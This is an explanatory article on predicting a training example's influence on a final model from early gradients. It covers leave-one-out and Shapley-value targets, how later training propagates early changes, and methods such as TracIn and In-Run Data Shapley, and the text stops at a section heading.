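# Predicting a training example's effect on the final model from early gradients

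## What exactly is being predicted, and from what?

Training-data influence is the effect that one training example has on a finished machine-learning model. Research on measuring it is also called data attribution or data valuation. The obvious way to measure it is to train the model with and without the example and compare the results. Doing this for every example in a large dataset takes too much computation, so researchers look for substitutes. One of the least demanding is to measure the size of each example's gradient near the start of training, which is how strongly the example pushes the model's parameters to change, and use it to predict the example's effect on the final model. The accuracy of the prediction depends on which early measurement and which final effect are chosen, and papers differ on both.

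### Training in brief

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Its loss on an example is a number that grows as its prediction gets worse. Gradient descent lowers the loss by many small corrections. At each step the training program draws a group of examples, the batch. Every example in the batch has a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that points in the direction in which the loss on that example rises fastest. The program adds the gradients up and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

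$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters before step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, and $\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ for the gradient of the loss on example $z$. The learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the update. Developers check progress with the validation loss, which is the loss on examples held back from training. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one point in training.

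One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Image classifiers usually train for many epochs. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) cites a run of 200, where "early" can mean the second time the model sees the same photograph. Large language models often train for only one epoch and see each text once, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) points out. "Early" can then mean a point before the model has seen most of its data. The Pythia language models, analysed in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026), trained for 143,000 steps with 1,024 text sequences per batch, and 154 checkpoints of each run are public.

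### What one can measure early

The simplest statistic is the length of an example's gradient, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In any one run it depends partly on the parameters' random starting values, so Paul and colleagues average it over ten runs and call the result the GraNd score. Their EL2N score instead uses the length of the difference between the network's predicted probabilities and the ideal output, also averaged over runs. Suppose a classifier with three labels gives a photograph the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first label is correct, the ideal output is 1, 0, 0, so the differences are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their length is 0.37. If the third label is correct, the length is 1.16. A related statistic, the forgetting score, counts how often an example goes from correctly to incorrectly classified. It takes longer to accumulate because the network must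 first classify the example correctly.

None of these has a sign. A long gradient moves the parameters a lot, but possibly in a direction that raises the validation loss. Gradient alignment, the dot product of the example's gradient with the gradient of the validation loss, can be positive or negative. For example, in a toy model with two parameters and a validation gradient of (2, 0), one training example might have the gradient (3, 4) and another (−3, 4). Both gradients have length 5, so the examples tie when ranked by length, but their alignments are 6 and −6. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on the first example lowers the validation loss by about 0.06, and a step on the second raises it by about 0.06.

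This arithmetic is quite accurate for a single step. In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) tested it on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and found that the estimated change in loss was generally within 10 per cent of the true change. Forecasting the effect on the final model is difficult because of the thousands of steps that follow.

### What the early number should predict

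The target closest to the everyday meaning of "effect" is the leave-one-out effect. If $L(S)$ is the final validation loss after training on the set $S$, and $D$ is the full training set, then

$$\text{LOO}(z) = L(D \setminus \{z\}) - L(D)$$

which is positive when the example helped. Measuring it for $n$ examples takes $n+1$ complete trainings, and in practice more. Two runs on identical data end in somewhat different models, and the difference can swamp the effect of one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, put the number of runs needed for each example at the order of $1/\sigma^2$ for an error of $\sigma$, so halving the error costs four times as much training. A narrower version, the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, removes the example from one step of one particular run and leaves everything else unchanged.

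A second target comes from cooperative game theory. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat training examples as players who jointly earn the model's performance, and share it out by the Shapley value:

$$\phi(z) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \frac{V(S \cup \{z\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

where $V(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on $S$. In words: shuffle the examples, add them to an empty training set one at a time, credit each with the improvement it brings on arrival, and average over all possible orders. It is the only way of dividing the total that gives nothing to an example that never changes the result, gives equal shares to interchangeable examples, and adds up correctly when the performance measure is itself a sum. An exact calculation can require a model for every subset of the data, $2^n$ of them.

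Data pruning experiments use another target, which is a property of a set of examples. Paul and colleagues score each training example, keep a chosen fraction, train newly initialized networks only on that fraction, and measure their accuracy on test images.

These targets can differ widely when the training set contains duplicates. Suppose a model with no training data gets 50 per cent of test questions right. Training on example A raises its score by 20 points, A′ is an exact copy of A, and B teaches it something unrelated that adds 8 points. The model scores 78 per cent when trained on all three.

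| Example | Leave-one-out effect (points) | Shapley value (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| A′ | 0 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 8 |

Removing either copy has no effect because the other remains, but removing both lowers performance by 20 points. B is the most valuable example by leave-one-out effect and the least valuable by Shapley value. The Shapley values add up to the 28 points gained from training, whereas the leave-one-out effects add up to only 8. But choosing the two examples with the highest Shapley values would select both copies and give 70 per cent, while choosing A and B would give 78.

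*Dealer* (2020), a proposal for a data marketplace, notes that an exact copy reduces an example's leave-one-out value to zero, however important the example is. For a network trained by gradient descent, the value is only approximately zero, because two copies contribute twice the gradient of one and removing one slightly changes the training path.

The selection problem is not limited to exact copies. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, study an idealised learner that needs only one example from each of several equal-sized groups of interchangeable examples. All leave-one-out effects are then zero, all Shapley values are equal, and choosing the top scorers amounts to drawing at random. In an experiment with ten groups and a budget of ten examples, selection by Shapley value covered 6.0 groups, while a procedure that took account of its earlier picks covered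 9.7. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, found that subsets with the same total Shapley value could differ widely in accuracy. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) shows theoretically that, without assumptions about how performance depends on the training set, selection by Shapley value can be no better than guessing. According to earlier work that Tian and colleagues review, the method does better on pools with a lot of bad data, presumably because selection then mostly requires avoiding the bad examples.

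Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the underlying difference as one between necessary and sufficient points. Removing a necessary point lowers performance even if the rest of the data remains, while a sufficient set can replace the full dataset. A successful pruning experiment is evidence that the retained examples are sufficient, but only weak evidence that the score used for pruning predicts leave-one-out effects.

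### Comparing two rankings

Early scores and final effects have different units, so studies often compare only their orderings, using rank correlation. Suppose an early score ranks five examples P, Q, R, S, T, and their true effects rank them Q, P, R, T, S. Of the ten pairs, eight are in the same order in both rankings and two (P with Q, S with T) are swapped. Kendall's coefficient is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of swapped pairs, divided by the total, or (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Spearman's coefficient uses how far each example moved. Four examples moved one place, so the squared distances sum to 4 and the coefficient is $1 - 6 \times 4/(5 \times 24) = 0.8$. Both coefficients are 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, but a Kendall figure from one paper can't be compared directly with a Spearman figure from another. Both also ignore the size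 of the effects, so they would be the same whether Q's true effect was slightly larger than P's or a hundred times larger.

### Three questions that look like one

"Do early gradients predict influence?" can mean at least three things.

The prediction can be about an example's influence later in training. Suppose a network trains for 100 epochs to tell bird species apart, and in the second epoch a photograph of a heron is among the examples whose gradients align best with reducing validation loss. The task is to predict whether the photograph will still be among them in epoch 60.

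The prediction can be about the whole training run. For example, a hospital trains a model on 10,000 patient records, one of which has a mistyped age, and in the first epoch that record's gradient pushes the model toward higher validation loss. The goal is to predict from that gradient whether the finished model would have been better if the record had never been in the training set.

The question can also be about timing. If a language model trains on an encyclopedia article about chlorine only once, would the article affect the final model more if it appeared in the first week of training than in the last?

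A forecast made early in training can predict an example's influence over the whole run but fail to predict its later influence, because the whole run includes the early part. Suppose five examples lower the loss by 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units early in training, and by 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 units late. The late order is the reverse of the early one, a rank correlation of −1. The totals are 11, 9.5, 8, 6.5 and 5, so the early order matches the whole-run order perfectly. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (Xu and Wu, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after estimating the effect of removing examples during separate stages of training. The Kendall correlation between early and late influence was 0.18, with a standard deviation across runs of 0.21, while that between early and whole-run influence was 0.74. The early influence was also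 an estimated removal effect, which takes much more computation than a gradient length, so the result tells us more about how early influence relates to whole-run influence than about how well simpler scores predict either.

The reverse failure is also possible, where the early score correctly forecasts the later one but not the leave-one-out effect. Two copies of a useful example may both stay well aligned with the validation loss for much of the run, but the leave-one-out effect of each will still be close to zero because the other copy remains.

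Predicting when training data has the most influence is different from predicting which examples have the most influence. Wang and colleagues found that in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the average influence of a batch on the final model was high for a very short period at the start, low for a long stretch, and then rose again. This pattern does not show which of two texts in the same early batch mattered more. The period of greatest influence also depends on the outcome measured. In an experiment in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), leaving out the example "dog" for a fixed stretch of training affected what the network learned about "cat" most when the stretch began around step 6,000, but the critical period for the effect on "sparrow" was different.

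### Why an early answer is worth having

The most common motive is to select training data with less compute. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists lower cost and a smaller carbon footprint among the reasons for filtering, and puts Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages often used to train language models, at around 250 billion pages. A score available only when training ends comes too late to save compute on that run. Early scores also take compute to produce. One of the EL2N scores of Paul and colleagues requires ten runs of 20 epochs, or 200 epochs of training in total, so the saving comes mainly from reusing the reduced dataset for later models. When Wang and colleagues selected batches by gradient alignment only during roughly the first 4 per cent of training, they obtained about half the benefit of selecting throughout.

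Removing faulty data early is a more modest and possibly easier goal, since it only requires the bad examples to rank near the bottom. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes that detecting bad data generally requires the order of the values, not their size. Xu and Wu flipped 25 labels in a set of handwritten ones and sevens, then looked for them among the 25 examples with the most harmful estimated influence. For a convolutional network, a standard design for images, ranking by influence in the first epoch alone found about 18 of the flipped labels, and ranking by influence in the last epoch found about 24.

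Paying people for their data is a more demanding use, because the amounts matter and a high rank correlation is not enough. Jia, Dao and colleagues open *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) with the question "How much is my data worth?", and Ghorbani and Zou ask it for a thousand patients whose records train a model of heart disease. The answer depends on the choice of target. Under leave-one-out, the owners of A and A′ would both receive nothing. Copies also cause trouble under the Shapley value. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) proves that if someone duplicates an entire dataset and submits the copy, the original contributors' combined share falls by half, although the model has gained nothing. Payment can usually wait until training is over, so an early score would mostly be useful for reducing the computation needed, or for giving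 a provisional price to a buyer who wants one before the run is complete.

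## How does later training change the effect of an early gradient?

The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect follows a single gradient from the step where it moved the parameters to the end of the run. Suppose a run lasts $T$ steps and example $z$ is in the batch at step $s$. If this run ends with parameters $\theta_T$, and a repeat that leaves $z$ out of the update at step $s$ ends with $\theta'_T$, the effect is

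$$\text{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z) = L_{\text{val}}(\theta'_T) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)$$

where $L_{\text{val}}$ is the validation loss and a positive value again means that the example helped. The same text can have one value at step 100 and another at step 100,000.

The value is also specific to one training run, and researchers disagree about whether that is desirable. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, consider the effect in any single run noisy and idiosyncratic, and estimate an average over many possible runs. Wang and colleagues prefer the single run because a company that deploys a model usually wants to know how the data affected that model. Measuring either effect exactly would require repeating the rest of training for every example, so both groups approximate.

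### Deriving the formula

The two runs are identical until step $s$. There the original run subtracts $\eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$ from the parameters and the repeat doesn't, so after the step they differ by

$$d_{s+1} = \eta_s \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

From then on both runs use the same batches, but they compute the gradients at slightly different parameters, so the gradients differ as well. The size of that difference depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which its slope changes. With one parameter, curvature is a single number, the second derivative. With $p$ parameters it takes a $p \times p$ matrix, the Hessian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the rate at which the $i$-th entry of the gradient changes when the $j$-th parameter moves. Let $H_t$ be the Hessian of the loss on the batch at step $t$. For a small difference $d_t$ between the runs, their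 batch gradients differ by about $H_t d_t$, and therefore

$$d_{t+1} \approx d_t - \eta_t H_t d_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, d_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Every later step multiplies the difference by another such matrix. The dot product of the final difference with the final validation gradient gives the change in validation loss:

$$\text{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)^{\top} \Big[ (I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1}) \Big] \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$$

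The expression in square brackets is the propagation product. Its factors run from the last step on the left to step $s+1$ on the right. Because the factors are matrices, changing their order generally changes the product.

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) derived the first version of this formula in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which trains on randomly drawn batches. They call the parameter difference between the original run and a counterfactual run SGD-influence, where the counterfactual run leaves the example out at every step where it appears. When training lasts several epochs, they apply the formula to each appearance and add up the results.

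Someone standing at step $s$ has only some of the factors:

| Factor | Meaning | Available at step $s$? |
|---|---|---|
| $\nabla \ell(\theta_s, z)$ | The example's gradient | Yes |
| $\eta_s$ | The current learning rate | Yes |
| $\eta_{s+1}, \dots, \eta_{T-1}$ | The later learning rates | Only if the schedule and length of the run are already settled |
| $H_{s+1}, \dots, H_{T-1}$ | The curvature of the loss on each later batch, at the parameters reached by then | No |
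| $\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)$ | The final validation gradient | No |

Scoring an example by the length of its early gradient uses only the first row. Gradient alignment uses more, but it replaces the final validation gradient with the current one and the whole propagation product with the identity matrix. It would be the right formula if training stopped immediately after step $s$. For a longer run, it is reliable only if later training mostly preserves early changes and the validation gradient keeps roughly the same direction.

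### A model with two parameters

Suppose the loss has curvature 1 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, the learning rate is 0.1, and 50 steps remain. Example A has the gradient (10, 0) and example B has (0, 2). For simplicity, the validation gradient is (1, 1) both now and at the end of training. A scores five times as high as B on both early measurements, with a gradient length of 10 compared with 2 and an alignment with the validation gradient of 10 compared with 2.

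Each later step multiplies a change in the first parameter by $1 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.9$ and a change in the second by $1 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.99$. After 50 steps, A's contribution is $10 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.05$ and B's is $2 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 1.21$, both still to be multiplied by the learning rate at step $s$. B's effect is then more than twenty times A's. A's effect would be larger only if 16 or fewer steps remained.

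The ranking also depends on the later data. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature along a parameter grows with the square of the input feature that the parameter multiplies. If the second feature is weak in the later batches, the curvature along the second parameter is low and B's change survives. If the later batches contain enough of that feature to raise the curvature to 1, B's contribution falls to $2 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.01$, and A again has the larger effect. Lowering the learning rate for the rest of the run changes the ranking in a similar way but preserves much more of both effects.

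| What happens after step $s$ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Training stops | 10 | 2 |
| 50 steps, curvatures 1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.21 |
| 50 steps, later data raise the second curvature to 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 50 steps, curvatures 1 and 0.1, later learning rate 0.01 | 6.05 | 1.90 |

The gradients at step $s$ are the same in all four rows, but the final ranking differs. Predicting that ranking from the gradients therefore requires assumptions about the later data and learning rates.

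### How much survives in a real network

Bae and colleagues generalize the calculation by dividing training into segments and treating the average curvature as constant within each. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, the share of a change that remains after $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$ is then about $e^{-\eta K \sigma}$. For the two-parameter model, this gives 0.007 and 0.607, close to the exact shares of 0.005 and 0.605. Later training shrinks changes more along high-curvature directions than along low-curvature ones, and the amount of shrinkage depends on the learning rate summed over the remaining steps.

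In a real network these directions rarely coincide with individual parameters, so a training step can also rotate a parameter change. If the Hessian has 1 on its diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere, one step at learning rate 0.1 turns the change (10, 0) into (9, −0.5). An example that at first moved only the first parameter now also affects the second.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured how a complete training run affects small changes in the starting parameters. They trained a network with one hidden layer and 4,810 parameters on small images of digits for 25 epochs. They computed the derivative of the final parameters with respect to the initial ones, which is the propagation product for the whole run, adjusted for the optimizer's momentum. This matrix stretches or shrinks changes by a separate factor along each of 4,810 perpendicular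 directions. About 3,000 of the factors were extremely close to one, about 750 were below one, and about 500 were above one, some by orders of magnitude.

Later training can shrink an early change or, when the loss curves downwards, enlarge it. If the second curvature in the toy model were −0.1, each step would multiply B's change by 1.01, and its contribution would grow from 2 to about 3.3.

The 3,000 directions in which changes pass through training unchanged are of little use for forecasting validation loss, because they mostly don't affect it. Belrose and Scherlis found that moving the trained parameters along these directions had almost no effect on predictions for held-out digits, and that training confined to them made no progress. The part of an early gradient that affects validation loss therefore lies mainly in the remaining directions, where later training does change its size.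 The set of unchanged directions depends on the data. Shuffling the labels left it much the same, but replacing the digits with random noise nearly eliminated it. The network is tiny by current standards, and the proportions may be quite different in a large language model.

### Later examples that resemble an early one

The propagation product depends on later data through the Hessians, but a matrix with millions of rows doesn't show which later examples matter. Wang and colleagues rewrite the formula in terms of individual examples. They first replace each Hessian with an approximation, the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which they build from the gradients $g_t(z') = \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z')$ of the examples in the batch:

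$$H_t \approx \sum_{z' \in B_t} g_t(z')\, g_t(z')^{\top}$$

They then define the data value embedding $e_s(z)$ as everything in the influence formula except the final validation gradient. It is a vector with one entry per parameter, and it estimates how far removing $z$ at step $s$ would shift the final model. With the approximate Hessian, it satisfies

$$e_s(z) = \eta_s\, g_s(z) - \eta_s \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \sum_{z' \in B_t} \big( g_t(z') \cdot g_s(z) \big)\, e_t(z')$$

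The first term is the immediate effect of $z$. The sum then subtracts a multiple of each later example's embedding, and the multiple is large when that example's gradient has a large dot product with the gradient of $z$.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and an example with gradient (1, 0) is followed by one further step, whose batch contains a single example, also with gradient (1, 0). The later example's embedding is (0.1, 0). The dot product of the two gradients is 1, so the earlier example's embedding is (0.1, 0) − 0.1 × 1 × (0.1, 0) = (0.09, 0), which is 10 per cent smaller than it would be without the later step. The reduction would be 90 per cent if the later gradient were (3, 0) and zero if it were (0, 1).

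Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an early text about quantum computing. Its influence on the final model shrinks more if many texts on the subject follow than if few do, because the later texts could teach the model much the same thing. For the same reason, when the duplicates A and A′ from the previous section appear at different steps, training on the second reduces the effect of having trained on the first.

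Later examples with opposite gradients also count as "similar" here. Suppose the later example has gradient (−1, 0), as might happen with a copy of the text that has the wrong label. The dot product is −1 and the later embedding is (−0.1, 0). The two minus signs cancel, so the earlier embedding again shrinks to (0.09, 0). Under this approximation, a contradictory example erases as much of the earlier change as an agreeing one, because both raise the curvature along the same line.

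The approximation also can't reproduce the growth that Belrose and Scherlis found along about 500 directions in the digit experiment. A Gauss-Newton matrix never has negative curvature, so at a stable learning rate the approximate product can shorten a change but never lengthen it.

### Why the calculation runs backwards

Each embedding depends on the embeddings of all later examples, so the calculation has to begin at the end of the run. At the last step nothing follows, and an example's embedding is just its gradient times the learning rate. The program collects these results in a running matrix $M$, which is zero at the start. Moving back through the run, it computes for each example in the batch

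$$e_t(z) = \eta_t \big( g_t(z) - M g_t(z) \big)$$

and then adds $e_t(z)\, g_t(z)^{\top}$ to $M$ for every example in that batch before going on to the previous one. One backward pass covers every example in the run. At step $s$ itself, however, only the first term of the recursion exists.

During training, the method can compute each example's influence on the model at an intermediate checkpoint by starting the backward pass there. The influence on the final model is this result multiplied by the propagation product for the remaining steps, which isn't available until training has completed those steps.

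Hara and colleagues also work backwards, but they carry the validation gradient instead of the examples. Their program saves the batch, learning rate and parameters at every step. After training, it starts with the final validation gradient $u$ and repeatedly replaces it with $u - \eta_t H_t u$. In the two-parameter model, (1, 1) becomes (0.9, 0.99) after one backward step and about (0.005, 0.605) after fifty. To estimate the influence of an example used at a given step, the program multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of $u$ and the example's gradient at that step. It computes $H_t u$ directly, so it never needs to write out the Hessian $H_t$.

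This method uses the true curvature, but each new validation target requires another backward pass. Data value embeddings use the validation gradient only in a final dot product, so one set of embeddings works for any number of targets. The main obstacle is storage, since a full embedding is as large as the model. For a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on 1 per cent of the Pile, a large text collection, Wang and colleagues compressed the gradients to 1,024 numbers per layer and still needed 171 gigabytes. They used these embeddings to find the high, low and rising phases of average influence.

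### Comparisons with actual retraining

On small problems, researchers can check the estimates by retraining without individual examples. Hara and colleagues drew 200 training examples from a dataset, retrained without each one in turn, and repeated the experiment with 100 different draws. On handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST, the Kendall correlation between estimated and true influence was 0.95 for logistic regression, whose loss is bowl-shaped, and 0.45 for a small neural network. For the neural network, the overlap between the 20 most influential examples according to the estimate and the 20 according to retraining was equivalent to about 11 shared examples.

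The accuracy of the estimates depends considerably on the network and training settings. Using essentially the same formula, Xu and Wu report a Kendall correlation of 0.71 for a neural network on newsgroup posts, while Hara and colleagues reported 0.45 on the same task. In Xu and Wu's MNIST experiments, the estimates were less accurate for examples whose influence fluctuated strongly during training (0.63) than for those with stable influence (0.87).

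Wang and colleagues tested the data value embedding on a tenth of MNIST. They trained with plain SGD for ten epochs, then retrained without each of 100 randomly chosen examples, keeping the order of the batches. They removed each example either from the last epoch only or from all ten, in which case they summed its embeddings to get the estimate. With a small convolutional network, the Spearman correlation between the estimates and the retraining results was 0.818 for the last epoch and 0.682 for all epochs. A simpler fully connected network also gave high correlations.

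The usual alternative, the influence function, showed almost no correlation with retraining in the fully connected network. This method, which Koh and Liang introduced to machine learning in 2017, combines the example's gradient, the validation gradient and the inverse of the Hessian. All three come from the finished model, so two identical examples get the same score regardless of when they appeared in training. Wang and colleagues derive the influence function from the propagation formula by averaging over every step at which the example might have appeared and assuming that parameters, curvature and learning rate never changed. With curvature 0.1 and learning rate 0.1, the surviving shares over a long run are 1, 0.99, 0.98 and so on, which add up to 100, or one divided by 0.1 × 0.1. The influence function divides by curvature because of this sum, and the averaging removes the information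 about timing.

The MNIST correlations are less encouraging for early gradients than they seem. Removing an example from the last epoch leaves at most one epoch of later steps, which is the easiest case for the formula. Removing it from all epochs includes its early appearances, and the correlation was lower, but neither version tests an early appearance by itself. Both estimates also use the recorded gradients of every later batch and the final validation gradient, which a forecaster doesn't have at step $s$.

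### Adam, learning rates and long runs

Most large models are trained with Adam or AdamW instead of plain SGD. These optimizers keep running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and use them to set a separate step size for each parameter. Removing an example changes these averages as well as the parameters, so it continues to affect the size of later steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't account for this and use SGD as an approximation, including for the language models they trained with AdamW.

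Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the consequences. They trained four models with AdamW, reran training without individual examples at individual steps, and compared the true effects with two estimates. One was the data value embedding with its SGD assumption. The other was their own extension, which follows the removal through AdamW's running averages. The Spearman correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried were:

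| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
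| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Using the correct optimizer improves the estimate in every setting and nearly doubles the correlation for GPT-2, but the estimate is still poor at high learning rates. The SGD results for the language models also suggest some caution about individual scores in Wang and colleagues' language-model work. Averages over whole batches, such as those behind the three phases, may be more reliable than the ranking of single examples.

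Most of the error that remains under the AdamW formula comes from the first-order approximation. The derivation assumes that the difference between the two runs stays so small that both have the same curvature at every step. Each step adds a small error, which is larger at higher learning rates, and later steps carry it forward. In Deng and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the ranking of examples within a batch was nearly perfect close to the end of training and got worse the more steps remained. The effects of the earliest examples are therefore the hardest to estimate, even with a full record of the run. Belrose and Scherlis found that the same assumption failed along the direction that training magnified most once the initial change reached a length somewhere between 0.1 and 1, but held for lengths up to 1,000 along a typical direction that training left unchanged.

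The mathematical guarantees are weak for long runs. For losses that are not bowl-shaped, the error bound of Hara and colleagues grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even though they assume a lower learning rate for longer runs. Xu and Wu's bound grows exponentially with the number of steps times the learning rate. Wang and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the run, but they assume that curvature declines during training and that learning rates fall fast enough for their sum to stay below a fixed limit, however many steps there are. A schedule that keeps its learning rate up in longer runs violates the second assumption.

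Deng and colleagues used the AdamW formula to choose training examples during a run, scoring each candidate by its estimated effect on validation loss a set number of steps later. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps on MNIST. The best number of steps rose as the learning rate fell, from 5 at a rate of 0.01 to 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Looking further ahead captures more of how later training changes the example's effect, but beyond some point the accumulated error outweighs the extra information.

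All of these calculations also assume that the later batches stay fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when a model's behaviour influences its later training data, as when a recommendation system trains on clicks that its earlier recommendations produced. Selecting data by gradient alignment during training creates the same problem, because the current parameters determine which examples enter the next batch. Removing one early example can therefore change the later batches. If it does, the propagation product for the original run no longer describes what would have happened without that example.

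## Which valuation methods give an answer before training ends?

The propagation formula gives no answer until a run ends, but some other valuation methods, such as In-Run Data Shapley, produce a score after every step. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* groups In-Run Data Shapley with the backward method of Hara and colleagues because both value an example's use in one particular run and let that value depend on when the example was used. However, the two methods need different information, so their scores become available at different times.

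| Method | What it needs | When a score exists |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley | Gradients at the steps taken so far | After every step |
| Classical influence functions | Gradients and curvature at one checkpoint, normally the last | Normally after training |
| Data value embeddings, metagradients | A record of the whole run | After training and a backward pass |

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, starting from an idealized case in which each training step uses a single example. TracIn credits that example with the drop in loss on a chosen test example during that step. If the test loss goes from 5.0 to 4.6, then to 4.7 and then to 4.1, the credits are 0.4, −0.1 and 0.6, which add up to the total drop of 0.9.

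Real batches contain many examples, and there is no obvious way to divide the exact change in loss among them. The first-order approximation is easy to divide because it is a sum with one term per example, the learning rate times the gradient alignment. With the validation loss as the target, TracIn is

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$$

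where the sum runs over the steps whose batch contained $z$. In a small network trained on MNIST, the approximate change in loss at each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the true change.

Stopping the sum at step 500 gives the example's credit up to step 500. But computing it during training requires choosing the test examples in advance and tracking individual gradients at every step. Garima and colleagues therefore also propose a version that uses $k$ saved checkpoints, from steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

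$$\text{TracInCP}(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t_i}) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z)$$

This version assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate $\eta_i$. It evaluates every example at the same checkpoints, so it ignores the order in which the run used them. It can also score an example that wasn't in the training set, by estimating the effect a training step on it would have had at each checkpoint.

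Garima and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, rather than at the very beginning, when it fluctuates, or after convergence, when gradients are tiny. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did.

The main test was finding wrong labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The researchers changed 10 per cent of the labels and ranked examples by self-influence, the influence of a training example on its own loss. More than 80 per cent of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with less than half for two competing methods. In self-influence the two gradients in the formula are the same, so the score is a sum of squared gradient lengths weighted by learning rates. This makes it closely related to the GraNd score, which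 should therefore be interpreted with caution, because a long gradient can mean that the example is faulty.

The epoch 30 checkpoint also ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while the epoch 150 checkpoint ranked more mislabelled trucks there. Garima and colleagues suggest that the network learns different classes at different times.

### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang and colleagues derived nearly the same formula from the Shapley value. They treat each training step as a separate game whose players are the examples in the batch. The payoff to a subset of the batch is how much the step would have reduced validation loss if it had used only that subset. An example's In-Run Data Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values from all these games.

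Under the first-order approximation, an example adds the same amount to the payoff whichever other examples are present, so no averaging over subsets is necessary. The Shapley value is the learning rate times the gradient alignment, exactly as in TracIn. The second-order version also includes the curvature of the validation loss, $H_t^{\text{val}}$. With signs chosen so that a positive value means the example helped, its credit at step $t$ is

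$$\phi_t(z) = \eta_t\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t)^{\top} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) \;-\; \frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^{\top} H_t^{\text{val}} \sum_{z' \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z')$$

The second term accounts for overlap. If two examples in a batch push the parameters in the same direction along a curved part of the loss, their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley value splits the shortfall equally between them.

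Adding the credits of all the examples in a batch gives the second-order estimate of the loss reduction at that step. Adding up the steps then gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \sum_{z \in B_t} \phi_t(z) \;\approx\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[ L_{\text{val}}(\theta_t) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_{t+1}) \big] = L_{\text{val}}(\theta_0) - L_{\text{val}}(\theta_T)$$

because every intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. On GPT-2, the second-order estimate for a single step was generally within 4 per cent of the true change.

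### Three steps with two examples

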